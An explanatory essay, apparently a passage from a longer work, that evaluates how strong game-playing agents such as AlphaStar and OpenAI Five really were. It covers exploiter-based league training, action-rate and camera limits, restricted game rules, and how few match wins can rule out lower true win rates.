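Later projects changed how exploiters search, mostly because the original rules produced too little variety when researchers had less computing power than DeepMind. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league modeled on AlphaStar's, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept improving with training, but the league's strength and the variety of its strategies remained limited. According to Huang and colleagues, the TStarBot-X team then created several starting networks from different sets of human games, so that exploiters no longer always started from the same one.

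Huang and colleagues went further in their own system, ROA-Star, by assigning strategies to exploiters. They grouped about 121,000 human Protoss games by build order and chose 193 strategies that covered the different groups. During training, they recorded how often the main agent won with each strategy and how far it strayed from the prescribed build order. Each time an exploiter reset, it became one of the following:

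| Exploiter | Share of resets | Starting point | Assigned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | The current main agent | One that the main agent wins with most often |
| Explorative | 50% | The imitation network | One that the main agent follows least accurately |
| Unconditioned, as in AlphaStar | 20% | The imitation network | None |

An exploitative exploiter already plays as well as the main agent, so it doesn't need an easier curriculum. It improves one strong strategy, looking for weaknesses in the main agent's detailed control of its units. An explorative exploiter starts much weaker but learns a strategy that the main agent has barely played, so it may expose a gap in the main agent's planning. Both types keep the same strategy until their next reset.

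This approach produced more varied exploiters. Huang and colleagues had every exploiter from the first ten days play 100 games against the same opponent, recorded what it built, and calculated a diversity score from the differences. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229 and the rebuilt AlphaStar's scored 0.002. ROA-Star's exploiters also used strategies that AlphaStar's never found, such as placing key buildings far from their own base.

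To test whether the main agent became more robust, Huang and colleagues had all the players from both leagues' first ten days play each other, with 100 games per pair:

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar's average win rate looks respectable, but it won only one game in a hundred against one opponent, which the paper does not identify. If that opponent came from ROA-Star's league, AlphaStar's own exploiters may have missed a serious weakness. But the league contained strong main agents as well as exploiters, so the opponent might have been a much stronger player that beat nearly everyone.

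Unlike AlphaStar's agents, ROA-Star's also had a network that predicted the opponent's strategy, and they received a reward for scouting that improved the prediction. Separate five-day experiments support the claim that the exploiters contributed. The main agent became stronger when its exploiters followed randomly assigned strategies, and stronger still when they followed the ones Huang and colleagues selected.

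Even these exploiters rarely dominated the main agent. The main agent took about 44 billion steps over the full 50 days, and the time limit for a main exploiter was 400 million steps. If the exploiter ran at the same speed and always used its full time, it would have produced about 110 copies. It produced 113, so it can hardly ever have reached the 70% threshold before the time limit. Huang and colleagues describe the exploiters as evenly matched with the main agent, which is enough to provide useful practice. It also means that whether an exploiter reached the threshold would have shown little about how the main agent was changing.

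They also used held-out strategies in the same way as DeepMind, training four opponents on fixed strategies without exploiters. Here are the win rates of two five-day versions of the rebuilt AlphaStar, one of which had the extra network and scouting reward:

| Opponent's strategy | Without prediction and scouting | With prediction and scouting |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with Void Rays (flying units) | 54% | 60% |
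| Dark Shrine hidden away from the base | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers (ground units) with a special upgrade | 22% | 52% |
| Attack with Disruptors (explosive ground units) | 48% | 58% |

Under DeepMind's counting rule, the first version would count as beating one strategy out of four and the second as beating all four. Most of the improvement in win rate, however, was against Stalkers. Huang and colleagues don't state how many games they played for this table, but with 100 per cell, as in their tournaments, chance could easily produce the six-point differences.

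*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a similar league for a football simulator, with an attacking exploiter that tests the main agent's defence and a defending exploiter that tests its attack. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) uses knowledge of the main agent to help exploiters learn from fewer games, and tests the method on simple turn-based games, Atari games and the commercial fighting game For Honor. Exploiters that train faster could also make a better test, since the same amount of compute would allow more attempts from different starting points.

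### A trained opponent gives a lower bound

Training a new exploiter against the frozen final agent, as *Approximate exploitability* proposes, avoids the problem of a main agent learning to counter its own test. Let w(σ, π) be the probability that opponent σ beats the frozen agent π. The best possible opponent wins with probability

b(π) = max w(σ, π), over all opponents σ.

If training produces some opponent σ′, then w(σ′, π) ≤ b(π), because b(π) is the maximum over all opponents, including σ′. If an exploiter wins 80% of its games, b(π) is therefore at least 80%, however the exploiter was trained. If it wins only 30%, b(π) could still be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

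This holds for true win rates, but chance affects measured ones. An exploiter that wins 60 games out of 100 could have a true win rate between about 50% and 70%. The highest measured win rate among ten exploiters tends to be higher than that exploiter's true win rate, so researchers need to play new games with it before using its win rate as a bound. Similarly, a checkpoint's minimum measured win rate tends to be too low.

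Lower bounds can also mislead when researchers compare two agents. Suppose an exploiter wins 60% of games against agent A and 80% against agent B after the same amount of training. Agent A may be more robust, or it may have a worse weakness that takes longer to find. Reporting the win rate at several points in the exploiter's training helps, because a rate that is still rising at the end shows that the search stopped too early. Researchers could also plant a known weakness, such as by training an agent that never faces flying units, and check whether their exploiters find it. Neither DeepMind's paper nor Huang and colleagues' paper reports such a check.

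*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, applies the method to league training. It freezes each trained agent and trains an exploiter against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until the exploiter stops improving. The exploiter won about 94% of its games against the league-trained agent, whichever side of the screen it played on. *FightLadder* still concludes that league training can make agents more robust, but an agent trained with a worse method could have lost only about six more games in a hundred. Exploiters also won more than half their games against agents from every other training method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents the same experiment, infers that none of the methods came close to an unexploitable Nash equilibrium.

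These results show that an agent trained in a league with exploiters can still lose nearly every game to a new exploiter that uses an ordinary algorithm. They don't carry over directly to AlphaStar, whose league was far larger and started from human games. Nobody has published a similar test of the final AlphaStar agents at DeepMind's scale.

People also beat the *FightLadder* agents without training a network. The agents responded sensibly to some human play, for example by defending when attacked, but players could win fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using low kicks at the right moments.

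## Action-rate, camera and rule restrictions

Most of the tests so far set one program against another, with both sides playing through the same interface. In matches against people, the two sides use different interfaces. A program can read the game state as a list of numbers and send commands without a mouse, so it may win by making better decisions or by doing things that no person can. Blizzard designed StarCraft for human reflexes and hands, and Vinyals and colleagues argue that removing those limits turns it into a different game.

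DeepMind and OpenAI restricted their agents in different ways. DeepMind tightened its restrictions considerably between AlphaStar's December 2018 matches against professionals and its 2019 ladder games.

### Action rate

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). Speed matters most in battles, where a player who controls units one by one can defeat a larger army. In January 2019, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had averaged 277 APM in its wins over two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. MaNa averaged 390 and TLO 678. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

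Critics disputed this immediately. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the blogger Shamus Young called the system remarkable and did not object to the conditions of the match, but he did object to DeepMind's claims, which made it sound as if AlphaStar had played with human-like speed and perception. Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose analysis Boing Boing summarised, suggested that AlphaStar's speed came from learning from human games, where it picked up the players' habit of pointless repeated clicking. Under a strict limit, he thought, it would have wasted its actions on such clicks, so DeepMind had to raise the limit, and the agent then learned to use the extra actions for superhuman bursts.

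Five days after the announcement, DeepMind updated its post to explain that TLO's APM figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and repeatedly removed units from control groups (sets of units selected with one key) and added them back. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM, which leaves out redundant actions, were sometimes higher than either player's.

An average can hide such bursts. An agent that averages 180 APM over ten minutes could act at 500 APM in eight five-second bursts, all during battles, and at about 157 APM the rest of the time. A person who kept up a steady 270 APM would have a higher average but would act only about half as fast in those battles.

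Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found a similar pattern in the replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and peaked at 495 over five seconds, while MaNa averaged 270 and peaked at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early on, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, while disabling some of MaNa's units, killing the most vulnerable ones and moving its own out of danger.

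Korzekwa examined 15 replays of games between professionals to see how fast people act in combat. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. He could not confirm that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 in combat without padding or orders to build new units. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. In every win over MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more.

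These measurements are rough because Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. But only large errors could account for the gap, and AlphaStar's combat actions included no padding, so his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the matches is well supported.

But speed alone can't explain the wins. Vinyals and colleagues point out that earlier StarCraft bots performed tens of thousands of actions per minute, or viewed the whole map at once, without beating even strong casual players. AlphaStar had to run its economy and choose its battles well enough for its speed to help. The December matches show that a learned agent could play a competent full game, but not that it made better decisions than professionals. Korzekwa leaves open whether AlphaStar had learned long-term planning or whether StarCraft requires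 less of it than people had assumed.

#### The 2019 limit

For the ladder games, DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The December agents had a cap of 600 actions per minute over five seconds, or 50 actions. If DeepMind counted actions the same way for both caps, it cut the allowance by more than half.

The new cap is hard to compare with human speeds because DeepMind and the game count actions differently. According to DeepMind, selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target together make one agent action, but the game's APM counter can count them as three. Moving the camera uses up one of the 22 actions but adds nothing to APM. The cap is therefore 264 actions per minute by DeepMind's count and up to 792 APM by the game's. The lower figure would be ordinary for a professional in combat, while 792 would be far above anything Korzekwa found.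 The published cap also lets an agent take most of its 22 actions within one second and then wait.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the actions per minute (APM) of AlphaStar and of human players in the Battle.net games. The 99.9% columns give the APM that a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | Average: AlphaStar | Average: humans | 99.9%: AlphaStar | 99.9%: humans | Maximum: AlphaStar | Maximum: humans |
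|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar has a lower APM than the human players in every comparison, but the human peaks are a poor benchmark. A peak of 4,199 APM is 70 actions per second, which nobody can perform one at a time. Korzekwa explains that a player can hold down a key to repeat a command, and with the right settings the computer sends over 100 repeats per second. Zerg players do this to turn many larvae into soldiers at once. A machine with lower peaks could still be faster than any person in a battle. The Zerg agent's maximum of 1,192 APM is also higher than the 792 that the cap seems to permit, so the game must measure APM over less than five seconds or count some actions more than three times.

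Korzekwa also examined some ladder replays from players who believed they had played AlphaStar. In those replays, it peaked at 380 APM, outside combat. The check was informal, and players had identified their opponent only by its unusual behaviour, but it suggests that the bursts of rapid actions seen in December had largely gone. The 2019 results are therefore much better evidence of good decisions than the December ones. AlphaStar may still have had an advantage in precision, since it selects units and targets directly and never misclicks.

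#### What happened when DeepMind changed the limit

In small-scale experiments with main agents only, Vinyals and colleagues also compared AlphaStar's action cap with lower caps, down to no actions at all, and with a doubled cap and no cap. Lower caps significantly reduced the rating against the fixed test agents. To the researchers' surprise, higher ones did too. They suggest that agents allowed more actions may spend their training refining the control of individual units and learn fewer strategies.

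Extra speed may still be an advantage against people, even though agents with higher caps had lower ratings in this test. The runs were short, and an agent with a higher cap might have needed more time to learn both fine control and strategy. The opponents were also programs, and a person might lose to a burst of actions that another agent can answer.

AlphaStar's rating was lower at lower action caps, so its strength depended partly on how many actions it could take. This matters for judging fairness, because a stricter cap would probably have lowered its results against people too. The size of that effect is unknown because DeepMind tested only one cap on the ladder.

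In another test, the agent that had only imitated human games played against itself under different caps. The standard cap did not make it play worse. This weakens Pietikäinen's argument that copied clicking habits prevented DeepMind from setting a human-like limit, at least for the 2019 system. Counting only non-duplicate actions probably helped, since repeated clicks didn't use up the agent's allowance.

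### Reaction time

AlphaStar's reaction time depended on two delays. Each action took effect about 110 ms after the observation it was based on. After each observation, the agent also decided how long to wait before looking again. These waits averaged 370 ms and could last several seconds.

The average reaction time is not simply the sum of 110 and 370, because something unexpected can happen at any point during a wait. If L is the fixed delay and d the length of a wait, an event at a random moment gets a response after an average of

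L + E[d²] / (2 · E[d]),

where E stands for the average over all waits. If every wait lasted exactly 370 ms, an event would on average occur halfway through one, and AlphaStar would respond after 110 + 185 = 295 ms. Uneven waits make the average longer, because more events fall within the long ones. If half the waits lasted 100 ms and half 640 ms, their average would still be 370, but the average reaction time would be about 394 ms.

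AlphaStar could choose short waits during battles, so its reactions there may have been faster than calculated here. Vinyals and colleagues published the overall distribution of waits, but not how they differed between battles and quieter moments. As with APM, the average may not reflect AlphaStar's speed at the moments that decide a game.

OpenAI Five's reaction time varied much less. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent observed every fourth frame. The game ran on for another four frames while the network chose an action. The agent therefore responded to new information after five to eight frames, depending on when it appeared, which is 167 to 267 ms, or 217 ms on average. Berner and colleagues skipped frames partly to bring the agent's reactions closer to human speed, but they let the game run on during each decision to save computing time.

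Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human visual reaction time of 250 ms. That figure comes from controlled experiments, and they think it probably underestimates reaction times during a Dota game. They found little reliable data on professionals. The average difference of 33 ms is small, but OpenAI Five reacted equally fast at every moment to events anywhere on the visible map. A human player looking elsewhere may take far longer or miss the event altogether. OpenAI Five's timing in fights, particularly when it interrupts an enemy's action, is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

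Sony AI tested how delay affected its racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, which normally reacted in under about 30 ms, much faster than any human driver. It retrained the agent with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms, and reported in *Nature* in 2022 that all three versions still set superhuman lap times. This is good evidence that fast reactions did not explain Sophy's speed around the track. But these were time trials, in which the agent drove alone and could learn every corner in advance. The result is weaker evidence about races, where an opponent may swerve or brake suddenly, and weaker still about StarCraft or Dota 2, where opponents hide their intentions. A similar experiment with OpenAI Five, with longer delays and human opponents, would have shown how much of its strength in fights came from its reactions.

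### What the agent can see

Like human players, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could see only what their own units could see. Human players also have to choose where to look, and whether the agents had to do the same affects how much their results show about managing attention.

The agents that beat MaNa and TLO were not restricted to a limited camera view, but DeepMind argued that they still focused their attention, because they switched between places about 30 times per minute, much as the two professionals did. That figure counts only changes in where the agents acted. An agent acting in one place could still notice an attack elsewhere immediately, without using an action to look.

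After the December matches, DeepMind trained two new agents against the same league for seven days, one that had to move a camera and one that did not. DeepMind estimated internally that both exceeded a rating of 7,000 on Battle.net's scale and that the camera agent was almost as strong as the other. But MaNa beat a prototype with a camera in a live match in January. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* observed that AlphaStar lost as soon as DeepMind removed one of its superhuman advantages.

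The camera may not have caused the loss, because the prototype had also trained for less time than the agents that beat MaNa. It had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and Korzekwa calculates from DeepMind's data that those agents lost 94% of their games against the ones that later faced MaNa. MaNa had also already played AlphaStar five times and may have found a weakness that the earlier agents shared. Korzekwa considers the camera and the short training the more likely causes, partly because the prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map.

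DeepMind's comparison suggests that the unlimited view added little to an agent's rating among other agents. It does not test DeepMind's claim that click rate and reaction time were unimportant, because it compared the two agents only by how they saw the game.

The 2019 AlphaStar played all its ladder games with a camera. For enemy units outside the camera view but within sight of its own units, it received only the owner, the position and a basic display type. It could place buildings only inside the view. This is close to the human situation, in which a small overview map shows coloured dots for units off the screen, but some differences remained:

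- AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, while people have to rely on control groups or drag a box with the mouse.
- It could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can, though it was less accurate than a person within the view.
- Its data included details that people have to remember or infer, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades and how soon it could attack again.

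Vinyals and colleagues believe AlphaStar did not exploit its extra freedom in selecting and targeting, because it had learned from human games and kept to human habits. Korzekwa noticed that the suspected AlphaStar accounts on the ladder never used control groups, although every strong player he had seen used them. That fits an agent that selects units directly, so at least some of the extra freedom affected how it played.

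Vinyals and colleagues also compared two agents trained only to imitate human games. The one with the camera won fewer games against StarCraft II's built-in Elite bot, so the camera made the game harder for a program that learned by imitation. The comparison doesn't measure how much the camera weakened AlphaStar after full training. Because of the camera, the 2019 ladder results are still stronger evidence than the December matches that AlphaStar could divide its attention, even if it had better information than a person.

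OpenAI Five did not use a camera. At every step, each of its five networks received about 16,000 values, including the position and movement speed of up to 189 units in view, their health over the last 16 steps (about two seconds), and the heroes' items and abilities. A human player could have found all of this, but not all at once, because they would have had to move the camera and open menus. The five networks also received nearly identical information and passed part of their calculations to one another, while human teammates have to tell each other what they have noticed.

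Berner and colleagues acknowledge these differences but do not believe they significantly bias comparisons with people, though they offer no experiment to support this. An effect in Dota 2 seems likely because AlphaStar's imitation agent did worse with a camera, although a Dota 2 player usually follows one hero and has fewer places to watch. OpenAI Five's wins are still evidence that it could play well without seeing its opponents' hidden moves, because the same parts of the map were hidden from both teams. The wins are much weaker evidence that its teamwork was better than that of human professionals.

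### What the professionals thought

Scientific American reports that critics called the December matches unfair because of AlphaStar's speed and precision, and that DeepMind restricted its reflexes before the European ladder games. DeepMind developed the new conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees. TLO advised on the conditions and approved them. In the statement published with the AlphaStar paper, he wrote that the agent had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that it was better than people in some ways and worse in others. He also noticed that AlphaStar no longer always caught every attack when he attacked in several places.

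TLO was well placed to judge because he had lost to the earlier version and could compare the two. But he was also an author of the paper and had helped set the limits, so his approval is not an independent check. His statement is a professional's impression that the game was fair, and a player can't tell by impression alone whether a five-second burst was slightly faster than any person could manage.

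MaNa, who had advised the team but was not an author, said that the caps and the camera made the games compelling, and that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Another adviser, the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, said AlphaStar had "the reflexes and speed of the best pros". The three comments are consistent with the APM measurements. They support the view that AlphaStar's control in 2019 was at or near the top of the human range, but not that its speed was typical of the players it met on the ladder.

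### Which version of the game

Restrictions on a game's rules affect both sides, so they may look fair. But an agent that trains only on the restricted version knows it thoroughly, while its opponents have learned the full game. The 2019 AlphaStar played standard StarCraft II with all three races. OpenAI Five always played a reduced version of Dota 2, and OpenAI relaxed the restrictions over time:

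| Date | Conditions of OpenAI Five's matches |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Both teams played the same heroes, without invisibility and with several couriers |
| 5 and 9 August 2018 | Teams drafted their heroes, except in one game where the audience drafted, and had several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | A third party provided the line-ups, and each team had one courier |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | Drafted, pre-set or identical line-ups, with one courier per team |

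A courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. In a normal game at the time, each team had one, and the enemy could kill it. Until August 2018, every hero in OpenAI Five's matches had its own courier that nobody could kill. As OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains, these couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking instead of going home to recover. OpenAI Five developed its aggressive style of play under this rule. Many observers felt they were not watching real Dota.

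OpenAI Five began training with a single courier only about a week before its matches at The International, the annual world championship, and lost both. OpenAI attributed the losses to too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts, not to the new rule. The opponents were also much stronger than in the matches 17 days earlier, and OpenAI Five no longer drafted its own heroes. Because so much changed at once, it's unclear from the losses how much the courier rule mattered. OpenAI could have tested this by having the new agent play the old one under each rule.

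The earlier wins are therefore evidence of skill at a game with unlimited deliveries, and some of that skill may not have carried over to play with the normal courier. The later wins do not have this problem because OpenAI Five had trained with the normal courier for months by then.

Other restrictions remained to the end. OpenAI excluded items that let a player control several units at once, such as Manta Style and Helm of the Dominator, because supporting them would have been technically complicated. Scripts handled buying items, deciding which items to keep ready for use, choosing the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlling the courier. In matches, each hero's main purchases followed a fixed list, so the agent could not change its items to counter its opponents as human players do.

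Berner and colleagues think the agent would eventually have played better without these scripts. If so, the scripts were a handicap in the later matches, and the wins do not depend on them. But the scripts also spared the agent from learning a difficult part of the game. They undercut OpenAI's claim that OpenAI Five taught itself Dota "from scratch", because people had written part of its strategy.

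The limit of 17 heroes also made the draft much easier. OpenAI Five did not learn to draft, so a program chose its heroes using the network's estimate of its chance of winning at the start of a game. With 17 heroes, there are only 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, so OpenAI could calculate the estimate for every one in advance. At each turn, the program picked the hero that gave the best result if the opponents replied as well as possible. All 117 heroes would have given about 22 quadrillion combinations, which is too many to list.

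In the first game against OG, the world champions, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. OG was drafting from a small pool of heroes, a restriction professionals do not normally face, and if the estimate was accurate, OG's chances fell considerably before play began. But the estimate comes from games OpenAI Five played against itself, and a human team might use the same heroes better or worse.

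To test whether the hero pool could have been larger, Berner and colleagues trained small agents with different numbers of heroes. Early in training, an agent learning 80 heroes progressed about 20% more slowly than one learning 17. They suggest that a run the size of Rerun, the second agent they trained from scratch, could reach a similar level with 80 heroes in about 20% more time.

To compare the agents fairly, Berner and colleagues tested all of them with the same five heroes. The experiment therefore measured how much learning 80 heroes slowed progress on those five, but not how well an agent played the other 75. They also warn that the slowdown could become worse later in training, so the experiment does not show that an agent trained on 80 heroes would have beaten professionals at the full game. OpenAI Five's victory over OG shows that it could beat the best players at 17-hero Dota,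 with its own reactions and view of the map, but leaves open how it would have done with the other 100 heroes.

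## Scheduled matches against professionals

OpenAI and DeepMind both arranged matches against named strong players, with fixed dates and agreed rules. OpenAI Five played 20 games in these matches between August 2018 and April 2019 and won 15. AlphaStar played 11 between December 2018 and January 2019 and won 10. Match results are easy to understand, but no match had more than five games, so luck, the choice of heroes or the opponents' unfamiliarity with the agent could have decided the outcome.

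### OpenAI Five, August 2018 to April 2019

Berner and colleagues list OpenAI Five's major matches with the length of each game, rounded here to the minute:

| Date | Opponent | Setting | Result | Games won (minutes) | Games lost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five top players, four with professional experience | Public | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 | 17 | 49, 39 |
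| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Public | 0–2 | – | 52, 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 | – |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 | – |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 | – |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Public | 2–0 | 38, 21 | – |

#### The audience draft

OpenAI called the match on 5 August a benchmark. The human players ranked in the top 0.05%, and 100,000 people watched the livestream at once. OpenAI Five drafted its own heroes in the first two games and won both. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes. They deliberately picked a bad line-up, and OpenAI Five lost.

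After each draft, the network estimated its chance of winning. OpenAI (2018) reports estimates of 95% for the first game, which human observers considered about even, 76.2% for the second and 2.9% for the third. The estimate reached 17% during the third game. The network learned to make these estimates by playing against itself, so 2.9% means that a copy of OpenAI Five would almost always win with the other team's heroes. The loss is therefore good evidence that a poor draft could make the agent lose, but weak evidence that the human players were better once the game began.

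The same reasoning makes the two wins weaker evidence that OpenAI Five played better than its opponents. If the estimates were right and the teams were equally good at playing their heroes, OpenAI Five would still have won both games with probability 0.95 × 0.762, or 72%. Its drafting program could have accounted for most of the result.

#### Losing the long games

Team Secret, a professional team, played OpenAI Five four days later under the same rules, losing the first game in 17 minutes and winning the next two. Two weeks after that, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, one to paiN Gaming and one to a Chinese team. paiN Gaming was one of the top 18 teams in the world, though it was already out of the tournament. Three members of the Chinese team had previously competed together.

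In August 2018, OpenAI Five won all three listed games that ended within 25 minutes and lost all five that lasted longer. This pattern alone doesn't prove a weakness in long games, because a team that is far ahead finishes sooner. It does fit Berner and colleagues' description of the agent at the time, which looked for large group fights instead of collecting resources for later. It often won in under 20 minutes after gaining an early lead, but if opponents avoided early fights, it fell behind and had no way to recover.

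According to OpenAI, the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games at The International. If this claim came from the network's own estimates, it was probably too optimistic, because the network had learned how well a copy of itself would do from a given position, and the copy had the same weakness in long games.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI (2019) attributes the later wins mainly to eight times more training compute. By August 2018, most of the project's computers were already training this one agent, so the extra compute had to come from longer training. The agent's experience grew from about 10,000 years of Dota to about 45,000. OpenAI also doubled the size of the network's memory layer three days after the second loss at The International, and later gave the agent new items, more information about its surroundings and control of buyback. The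 match results don't show how much each change contributed.

The final version of OpenAI Five won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure has the same bias towards newer agents as the ratings.

OpenAI also spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. Play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players, but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG, so OpenAI used 17 heroes. This is a reason to be cautious about Berner and colleagues' small experiment, in which an agent learning 80 heroes progressed only about 20% more slowly early in training.

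The agent's style changed too. It began giving more resources to its strongest heroes, as human teams do. When it was behind, it now avoided fights and gathered resources. In October it beat Team Lithium in games of 49 and 48 minutes, using line-ups from The International. These wins suggest that it had become better at long games, although the list does not show whether it was ever behind in them. (The game lengths may contain copying errors, since 31:33 appears for three different games, but the lengths of these two appear only once.)

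#### Twelve wins in a row

From October to April, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games. Five of these wins did not depend on its drafting program. Two against SG Esports were mirror matches, in which both teams play the same heroes, and three used line-ups set in advance. Another game, against Alliance, is listed as "reverse drafted", which may mean that the teams swapped line-ups. These games are better evidence of how well the agent played its heroes than the August benchmark, where good drafts could have explained the wins.

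The match against OG was a livestreamed best-of-three. OG had won The International in August 2018, but Alex Irpan pointed out in a blog post after the match that the ranking site GosuGamers placed the team about 11th by the following April. He did not think this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had also beaten other professional teams and could probably have beaten stronger ones with more training.

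About five minutes into the first game against OG, OpenAI Five lost three heroes in quick succession and its estimated chance of winning dropped. At around 18 minutes it killed three of OG's heroes in a row, and the estimate rose to 95%. It won in 38 minutes. Its 2018 version often couldn't recover after falling behind, so this is a sign of improvement, but it is a single game.

### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

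AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and MaNa 5–0 on 19 December, according to the dates in *Replays of Nature paper version* (2019), a copy of DeepMind's download page for the games. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, when MaNa played AlphaStar once more, live, and won.

The five wins over TLO are weaker evidence than the five over MaNa. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar's agents at the time could only play Protoss against Protoss. MaNa is a Protoss player, and the agents he faced had trained for longer.

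DeepMind appears to have used a different league agent in each December game. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, refers to ten agents with different strategies. One built many Disruptors, which are explosive ground units, while others relied on Stalkers that could teleport short distances.

Changing agents between games is reasonable when strategies beat one another in cycles, since an opponent who finds an answer to one strategy may not be able to use it again. But each 5–0 result therefore measures a group of agents, not a single one. MaNa and TLO never played the same agent twice, so the December matches are very weak evidence about how easily a person could learn to exploit any one agent.

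In January, MaNa faced an eleventh agent, the prototype that had to use a camera. The agent built a large army of Stalkers. MaNa scouted carefully and responded with an army of Immortals, ground units that do extra damage to armoured units such as Stalkers. Some of the December agents had also massed Stalkers, so he had probably seen the style before.

MaNa's win showed that a professional could beat an AlphaStar agent by identifying its strategy and choosing the right counter. One game is not enough to show that the prototype was weaker than the December agents, because an agent that won 75% of its games against MaNa would still have a 25% chance of losing any single game. DeepMind could have measured how much the camera mattered by having MaNa play 20 or more games against each version. At about ten minutes per game, 40 games would take roughly seven hours.

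In October, DeepMind (2019) called the January system preliminary and presented the final one, whose main results against people came from anonymous ladder games. AlphaStar also played exhibition games at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. The *Nature* paper was published two days earlier and doesn't include the conditions or results of those games, so it can't be used to add them to AlphaStar's record.

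### What a few wins can rule out

Suppose an agent wins each game with probability p, and the result of one game does not affect the next. Its chance of winning n games in a row is pⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, n straight wins rule out every value of p that would make such a streak less than 5% likely. The lowest value that remains is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

For two wins, this is the square root of 0.05, or about 22%. An agent that wins only a quarter of its games against a team would still beat that team 2–0 about 6% of the time. For ten wins, the limit is about 74%:

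| Games | Result | Lowest true win rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2–0 | 22% |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, December | 5–0 | 55% |
| AlphaStar against both players, December | 10–0 | 74% |
| OpenAI Five's private games, October to February | 10–0 | 74% |
| OpenAI Five's games, October to April | 12–0 | 78% |

These are lower limits, so the true win rates could be much higher. OpenAI Five's win over OG, the world champions, would be weak evidence without the private games before it. By this calculation, the two games against OG raise the limit only from 74% to 78%.

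A few losses are just as inconclusive. The two losses at The International rule out only win rates above about 78%. Adding the games against Team Secret gives OpenAI Five a record of 1–4 against professional teams that month, which rules out win rates above about 66%. Judging by the score alone, it could have been as good as those teams and had a bad month, but the long losses and OpenAI's own description of the agent's weaknesses make that unlikely.

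#### Games that aren't independent

The calculation treats all the games as separate tests against equally strong opponents. But a team that can't cope with an agent's style in one game will probably struggle in the next, so four wins over SG Esports are weaker evidence than one win over each of four comparable teams. In the extreme case where every game against a team has the same result, OpenAI Five's 12 wins count as only four, and the limit falls from 78% to 47%. The ten private wins were against three teams and would give a limit of 37%.

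OpenAI Five beat four professional teams without losing a game, which is fairly strong evidence that it was better than a typical professional team at this version of Dota on first meeting. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI Five would have done against the very best team, or in a long series against any of the four.

#### How long a match needs to be

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a simple strategy game in which players expand armies across a grid. Over many online games, the agent beat the two strongest human players but still lost often. It won 189–67 against one, a win rate of 74% with a lower confidence limit of 68%, and 32–18 against the other, a win rate of 64% with a lower confidence limit of 51%.

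An agent that wins 74% of its games against a player will win a two-game match 2–0 only about 55% of the time. Showing that an agent is slightly better than a player takes many more games. If its true win rate is 60%, researchers would need roughly 150 games to have an 80% chance of ruling out an even win rate.

At 45 minutes per game, 150 games of Dota would take a team of five professionals more than 110 hours, not counting drafts and breaks. StarCraft games are shorter and need only one professional, so 150 of them would take about 25 hours.

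### Why first meetings favour the machine

People improve against an opponent as they learn its habits, whereas OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not learn during their matches. A short series therefore measures how well a professional plays before having much chance to adapt.

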